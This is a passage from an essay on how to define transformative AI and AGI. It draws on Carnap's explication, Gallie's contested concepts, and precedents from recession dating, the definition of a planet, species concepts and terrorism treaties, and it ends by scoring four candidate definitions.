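In three of these uses, someone will later make a ruling that binds people who may want different answers. Traders have bet on opposite outcomes. OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration of AGI and Microsoft from a late one. A company with a new product may want its model to fall below a threshold that an evaluator thinks it has crossed. Combining forecasts requires a shared definition even when nobody has a stake in the answer. The median of the five forecasters' dates in the example would be meaningless because the dates don't all refer to the same thing.

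| Use | Who has to agree | What they have to agree on |
|---|---|---|
| A scored question or a bet | The people taking part and whoever resolves it | The event, the evidence and the deadline |
| A pooled or repeated survey | The organisers, with respondents following their wording | One question, or several that everyone answers |
| A contract | The companies that sign it | The event, who verifies it and what happens then |
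| A safety threshold | Whoever sets the rule, those it binds and those who test compliance | The capability, the test and the response |

For these uses, the parties must agree on a definition first. Before the outcome is known, a trader or a company can't be sure which wording will help them, so they have some reason to accept a fair one. Afterwards, each side knows which reading it needs. Microsoft and OpenAI would have found it much harder to agree on a test for AGI after OpenAI announced that it had built one.

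But in each case, only a small group has to agree on the definition. A single definition for all four uses would probably serve most of them badly. The profit threshold would make a poor safety rule, because a model could help someone attack a hospital's computers long before it could earn $100 billion. No company would sign away its rights based on how well a model plays *Montezuma's Revenge*. A survey organiser can ask researchers when they expect every occupation to be automated, but a government that waited for that before imposing safeguards would almost certainly be too late.

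## What do other contested terms show about precision and usefulness?

Economists, astronomers, biologists and diplomats rely on terms they have struggled to define. Some adopted a strict rule or held a vote, while others carried on with several definitions or none. Comparing the results requires a standard for judging definitions, and the philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed one.

### Replacing a vague concept with an exact one

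Carnap called the replacement of a vague concept by a more exact one "explication". He described the method in the opening chapter of *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), which also appeared in Czech as *O explikaci* (Carnap, 1968). One of his examples is "fish", a word people once applied to almost any animal that lived in water, including whales. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that covers only cold-blooded vertebrates with gills. Carnap thought such a replacement should meet four requirements:

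- Similarity: in most cases where people used the old concept, they can use the new one instead.
- Exactness: the rules for using the new concept are precise.
- Fruitfulness: people can use it to state many general truths, such as scientific laws or mathematical theorems.
- Simplicity: it is as simple as the other three requirements allow.

When zoologists excluded whales from the fish, they lost some similarity to the everyday concept but could say much more about all the animals that remained, such as how they breathe. Carnap accepted that a new concept could differ considerably from the old one if it was fruitful enough. He also thought it made little sense to ask whether an explication was correct, because the old concept was too vague to check it against. People could only ask whether it served them better than the alternatives.

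Carnap wanted people to explain informally what they meant by a term before making it exact. For example, someone might first say that by "salt" they mean what people put on food, not the wider class of compounds that chemists call salts, and then replace the word with "sodium chloride". Likewise, before choosing a growth rate to define TAI by, a person should say whether they mean a change like the one electricity brought or one like the industrial revolution.

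A definition can become more exact and stay similar to the old concept if its new boundary runs only through cases that people already found doubtful and leaves the clear cases where they were. But people usually want a boundary they can measure, and often they can measure only one of the features that went with the old concept. Many legal systems, for example, replace "adult" with "aged 18 or over". This rule is easy to apply, but it excludes some mature 17-year-olds and includes some childish 19-year-olds. Economic growth plays the same role in definitions of TAI. It would accompany many transformations, but not the slow takeover that Vinding imagined.

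Carnap also distinguished concepts that classify things ("warm") from concepts that compare them ("warmer") and concepts that measure them ("temperature"). A scientist with a thermometer rarely needs to decide what counts as warm. Forecasters can sometimes avoid classification in the same way. If they give probabilities for a range of possible growth rates in 2036, they don't have to decide whether 15% growth would be transformative.

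### Is transformative AI essentially contested?

Explication is useful only if people are willing to adopt the replacement. The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) that people will always dispute the proper use of concepts such as art, democracy and social justice, and can have good reasons for doing so.

He illustrated this with an imaginary sport that has no points or referees. The team that plays best is the champion, but each team's supporters have their own idea of good play. One team bowls for speed, for example, and another for direction. Supporters can offer real arguments and persuade people, but no general principle could settle which team plays best.

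Gallie set seven conditions for a concept of this kind. TAI meets some of them.

| Gallie's condition | Does TAI meet it? |
|---|---|
| The concept credits someone or something with a valued achievement | No. TAI could be a disaster |
| The achievement has several parts | Yes, if "achievement" can mean any large change. Output, science, jobs and political power could all be affected |
| People can reasonably rank the parts differently | Yes. Cotra chose growth, and Karnofsky later chose science |
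| What counts can change with circumstances, in ways nobody can predict | Partly. Nobody knows which technology will matter, but some definitions set a fixed threshold |
| Each side knows that others dispute its use, and defends its own | Partly. Some writers defend their choice, while others only state a definition |
| All sides accept the authority of an original example | Partly. Most writers appeal to the industrial revolution, but some prefer electricity |
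| Competition between the uses helps to sustain or develop what the original example achieved | No. Arguments about TAI do nothing for the industrial revolution |

TAI's failure to meet the first condition matters most. Gallie suspected that no purely descriptive concept could meet the next three. He argued that when people are only classifying facts, it is absurd to insist on one classification unless the evidence or their method gives them a reason to. People who define TAI often have such reasons, but the reasons depend on their purposes. A funder looking for extreme scenarios and an economist studying productivity can both be right to choose the definitions they do, without having to agree on one.

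Gallie distinguished essentially contested concepts from "radically confused" ones, in which a single term covers two or more concepts that people could use without dispute once they told them apart. People keep arguing about democracy even after they notice that they mean different things by the word. TAI is closer to a confused term, because two forecasters who separate their meanings of it can usually forecast both. The exceptions are people like Ana and Ben, who were arguing about what deserves attention.

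AGI fits the description of an essentially contested concept better than TAI does, because companies announce it as an achievement and their critics dispute whether they deserve the credit. TAI could become more like this if governments or companies started to take credit for a transformation. For now, TAI seems mostly vague and ambiguous, and more precise definitions can help with both problems.

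### Recession: a rule or a committee

A popular rule defines a recession as two consecutive quarters of falling inflation-adjusted GDP. American economists instead defer to a committee at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private non-profit organisation. The committee looks for a significant decline in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* names six monthly indicators, including employment, personal income and industrial production, but gives them no fixed weights. A downturn that is extreme in depth, breadth or duration can also qualify as a recession even if it is somewhat weaker on the other two criteria.

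NBER acquired its authority gradually. It published its first recession dates in 1929, and in 1961 the US Department of Commerce began printing them without endorsing them. The government has never compiled a rival list. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which produces the official GDP figures, leaves declaring recessions to NBER. Researchers depend on the dates to compare downturns, and politicians don't want a recession declared while they are in office.

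The 2020 downturn satisfied the two-quarter rule but not the usual wording of the committee's own definition, which requires a decline to last "more than a few months". Output fell at an annual rate of 17.4% between the last quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, or about 9% over the half-year, according to BEA's *Gross Domestic Product 2nd Quarter 2025 (Third Estimate)* (2025). However, NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement July 19, 2021* (2021) put the recession's length at two months, the shortest on record.

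NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement June 8, 2020* (2020) called the 2020 downturn a recession, even though it might prove brief, because the fall in employment and production was unprecedented and reached across the whole economy. The committee decided this before the second quarter had ended, sooner than anyone could have by applying the two-quarter rule.

In the first half of 2022, the US economy met the two-quarter rule for a recession, but NBER's committee did not declare one. BEA's *Gross Domestic Product (Third Estimate), GDP by Industry, and Corporate Profits (Revised)* (2022) reported that output had fallen at an annual rate of 1.6% in the first quarter and 0.6% in the second. Some commentators confidently called this a recession, but employers were still adding jobs and industrial production was still growing.

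In September 2024, BEA revised its figure for the second quarter of 2022 from a fall of 0.6% to growth of 0.3%, as Axios' *About that 2022 "technical recession"* (2024) reports. A year later, BEA put the first two quarters at −1.0% and +0.6%. These figures may have changed again in September 2026, when BEA reopened its data from 2021 onwards, according to its *Information on 2026 Annual Updates*.

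Frankel (2024), in *BEA revision confirms no recession in 2022*, argued that the 2024 revision vindicated NBER. Frankel is a former member of the committee, but the episode does reveal a weakness of the rule. The revision added 0.9 percentage points to an annual rate, which is less than 0.25% of one quarter's output, yet under the rule it was enough to turn a recession into no recession. The committee was less exposed to the error because it had other indicators and its definition requires a significant decline.

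The rule can also miss a recession. The US had a recession in 2001 without two consecutive quarters of falling GDP. When the committee announced in December 2008 that a recession had begun a year earlier, official estimates still showed higher output in each of the first two quarters of 2008 than at the end of 2007. According to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, anyone relying on the rule would have waited another year and a half for the crucial revision.

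Frankel notes that most other countries use the two-quarter rule, and that critics accuse NBER's committee of delay and of substituting the opinions of unelected professors for an objective test. The complaint about delay has some basis, since NBER lists gaps of four to 21 months between a turning point and its announcement. The committee waits because it wants to avoid any doubt and to let statisticians revise their data, and it has never changed a date since it was set up in 1978. The complaint about opinion is harder to answer, because the committee uses no fixed weights and an outsider cannot work out what it will decide.

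A similar committee for TAI could track world output, productivity, the share of work that AI does, the pace of research and the balance of power between countries. It could recognise a transformation that one of these measures missed, such as a slow takeover or a boom confined to Korinek's AI island. But its members would need broad trust, which NBER took decades to earn. Forecasters would also have to predict the committee's opinion, as they do whenever a panel settles a question.

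### Planet: a ruling by vote

The International Astronomical Union (IAU), the world body of professional astronomers, voted on a definition of "planet" in Prague on 24 August 2006. Astronomers had recently found Eris, an icy body beyond Neptune that seemed to be larger than Pluto. If Pluto was a planet, it was hard to see why Eris wasn't. The IAU also had a practical reason to decide, because it had one procedure for naming planets and another for smaller bodies.

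The members agreed that a planet in our solar system must orbit the Sun, must be massive enough for its gravity to make it nearly round, and must have cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. Pluto fails only the last condition, because it shares its region with many other icy bodies. The final definition leaves eight planets. An earlier draft, which required little more than the orbit and the round shape, would immediately have given twelve, including Eris and the asteroid Ceres.

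Only about 400 members of the International Astronomical Union, fewer than one in twenty, voted on the definition of a planet in 2006, and some planetary scientists rejected the result. The vote still settled the practical questions. Eris had an official name within three weeks, and textbooks and museums changed their lists of planets.

The vote had much less effect on research. It didn't change the mission of NASA's New Horizons spacecraft, which had left for Pluto seven months earlier and photographed mountains of ice there in 2015. Many geologists who study such worlds still call Pluto a planet because they care about what a body is like rather than what else is near its orbit. The definition doesn't cover planets around other stars. Astronomers have found thousands of those using a separate working definition, which mainly excludes objects above about 13 times the mass of Jupiter.

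The requirement that a planet clear its neighbourhood is also less exact than it looks, because no planet has done so completely. This causes little trouble, because each of the eight planets has thousands of times the mass of everything else in its orbital zone combined, excluding its moons, while Pluto and Ceres each have less mass than the bodies around them. Astronomers could draw the line almost anywhere in between and get the same list of planets.

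A scientific society could vote on a definition of TAI, and the result would be useful for naming conferences, organising bibliographies or writing introductory textbooks. It would probably change forecasts as little as the IAU's vote on the definition of a planet changed planetary science. The task would also be harder than the IAU's, because astronomers agreed about the facts and could test each proposal on Pluto, Eris and Ceres. Nobody has yet seen TAI or knows whether there will be a clear gap between transformative effects and merely important ones. If annual economic growth rises gradually from 3% to 30%, any threshold in between will exclude years that look much like those it includes.

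### Species: several definitions side by side

Biologists have more than twenty definitions of "species". The best known, Ernst Mayr's from 1942, groups organisms by whether their populations interbreed in nature. It doesn't work for bacteria, which reproduce without mating, or for fossils, and it is hard to apply to polar bears and brown bears, which occasionally produce fertile young together. Other definitions rely on physical form, ecological role or ancestry. Under some of the ancestry-based definitions, any population with distinctive traits is a species, so they tend to divide animals into more species than Mayr's does.

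The lack of a single definition of species has not hurt biology much. A researcher studying how mating habits keep populations apart can use Mayr's definition, which is based on interbreeding, and a palaeontologist can classify bones by their shape. Most familiar animals fall into the same groups either way. Problems arise when someone counts or compares species that different biologists have defined differently, and a survey that pools dates for different meanings of TAI has a similar problem.

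Officials applying conservation law have to decide whether a particular animal is protected. The US Endangered Species Act of 1973 protects "species", but it defines the term to include subspecies and, for vertebrates, distinct populations. A population of bears can therefore qualify whether or not biologists consider it a species, so many scientific disputes about species don't affect protection.

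A panel of the US National Academies had to decide whether the red wolf was a species, although biologists had not agreed on what a species is. Some researchers attribute some of the red wolf's genes to interbreeding between grey wolves and coyotes, and its claim to protection would be weaker if it were only a hybrid. Congress asked for an independent review, and in 2019 the panel concluded that the red wolf was a species.

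Classification can also change how endangered an animal appears. For years, the International Union for Conservation of Nature treated African elephants as a single species and listed it as vulnerable. In 2021 it assessed them as two species, listing the savanna elephant as endangered and the forest elephant as critically endangered. Some of the change came from newer evidence of decline, but the old category had also combined forest elephants with a much larger population that was in less danger.

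TAI research could work in the same way, with each study naming the definition it uses and nobody expecting the field to settle on one. Lawmakers could follow the example of the Endangered Species Act and list the kinds of AI system a law covers, without deciding which are transformative. A single category could also hide a danger, as it did for the forest elephants, because AI might overturn one country's labour market or military position while leaving world output almost unchanged.

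Definitions of species are easier to compare than definitions of TAI because biologists can apply several to the same wolves and see how often they agree. Researchers can compare definitions of TAI only on past technologies and imagined futures, so they may not discover how much two definitions differ until AI has met one of them.

### Terrorism: agreement on parts

UN member states have been negotiating a comprehensive convention on terrorism since 2000 without agreeing on a definition. They disagree mainly about whether it should cover people who fight a foreign occupation or the actions of a country's armed forces. A definition would decide whose violence the world condemns, so more careful drafting alone won't produce agreement.

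Governments have still concluded nearly twenty treaties and protocols against specific acts since 1963. The 1970 convention on hijacking makes it an offence for a person on board an aircraft in flight to seize or control it unlawfully by force or threat. A court can apply this without considering whether the hijacker is a terrorist or a freedom fighter. The 1997 convention on bombings similarly covers explosives in public places, though it excludes what armed forces do in an armed conflict. States that join these treaties must prosecute suspects or extradite them.

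Agreeing on only parts of a definition has drawbacks. Governments usually wrote these treaties after attacks exposed a gap. The convention on violence at sea, for example, dates from 1988, three years after gunmen seized the cruise ship *Achille Lauro*. A list of acts also doesn't suit every purpose. Negotiators of the 1999 treaty against the financing of terrorism had to describe what the money was for, so they referred to the offences in the earlier treaties and added a general clause about killing or seriously injuring civilians to intimidate a population or pressure a government.

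Leaving a term undefined can also do harm. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council required every state to criminalise terrorist acts and their financing, but did not define terrorism. Governments wrote their own definitions, and human rights bodies have complained that some of these cover peaceful opposition.

Governments that cannot agree on how to define TAI could still agree on rules for AI that breaks into protected computer systems or helps someone make a biological weapon. AI companies' safety frameworks already work roughly like this. But negotiators would have to write the rules before the first serious incident, whereas the writers of the terrorism treaties could usually learn from earlier attacks. A general clause covering unlisted dangers would help, although governments would probably argue about its wording as they have about the definition of terrorism.

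### When the change may happen only once

Of the four cases, recession is the closest model for measuring TAI, but recessions recur. NBER's chronology goes back to 1854, so economists can test a new rule on every downturn since then, as far as the data allow, and count its mistakes. This is how we know that the two-quarter rule catches most recessions but misses the one in 2001.

Only two past events, the agricultural and industrial revolutions, were as large as the change Karnofsky had in mind. Both unfolded over generations, and the agricultural revolution mostly predates written records. World output did not grow by 20% a year during either, so researchers cannot use them to test whether a 20% threshold would detect a change of that size. They could test the threshold for false alarms by applying it to electricity, computers and recoveries from war. This might show that a definition was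 too easy to meet, but not that it would detect transformative AI.

The indicators might also fail during the change itself. NBER's committee normally regards the survey of company payrolls as the most reliable measure of employment, but in early 2020 that survey counted workers on paid furlough as employed even though they were producing nothing. The committee therefore also consulted a household survey, which left those workers out. To see what had happened in the second half of March, it used unemployment benefit claims, which it usually gives little weight.

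The committee could make these adjustments because its members knew what furlough was and had other figures to consult. An AI transformation could pose a more basic problem. NBER treats production and employment as the main measures of economic activity, and both usually fall in a recession. If AI replaced workers on a large scale, production might soar while employment collapsed, and members would have to decide what the measures meant as well as how to weigh them.

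Delay would also do more harm. If the world economy were growing by 25% a year, it would expand by about 48% in the 21 months NBER took to make its slowest announcement. An announcement that late could still settle bets and help historians, but it would come too late to serve as a warning.

### How four definitions of TAI score

Carnap's requirements make it possible to compare the main ways of defining TAI. The table below considers these four:

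- The loose definition is Karnofsky's comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions.
- The growth threshold requires published figures to show world output growing by at least 20% in a year.
- The automation threshold requires AI to be able to do half of all paid tasks, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020.
- The panel is a standing committee like NBER's, which would apply the loose definition to many indicators.

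The scores are judgements, and the fruitfulness scores are the least certain. Carnap wanted concepts that support many general statements, but an event that may happen only once offers little to generalise about. A definition of TAI can still be fruitful if it connects to theories about causes and effects. The automation threshold does this because economists can start from the share of tasks that machines do and derive predictions about growth and wages.

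The scores should not be added up, because Carnap ranked simplicity below the other requirements and the importance of the remaining three depends on who is using the definition. Someone settling a bet needs exactness most, while a funder looking for the next major historical upheaval needs similarity more than exactness.

| Definition | Similarity | Exactness | Fruitfulness | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
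| Loose definition | High: it states the original idea directly | Low: it doesn't settle how large a "comparable" change is | Medium: it directs research towards AI's largest effects, but supports few claims that anyone can test | High: it fits in one sentence |
| Growth threshold | Medium: it covers an economic explosion but misses a slow, permanent takeover | High: one published figure decides, although statisticians may revise it | Medium: it connects to theories of growth, but doesn't identify AI as the cause | High: it needs one number and one data series |
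| Automation threshold | Medium: it covers the replacement of workers, but AI could meet it while laws kept society much the same | Medium: the percentage is exact, but people must judge whether AI can do each task | High: economists can derive effects on growth and wages from it | Low: it needs a list of tasks, their weights and a standard for success |
| Panel's judgement | High: members can recognise any kind of transformation | Low: nobody can work out the verdict in advance | Low: a single verdict without a fixed rule gives theorists little to build on | Medium: it is easy to describe, but needs members, evidence and a procedure |
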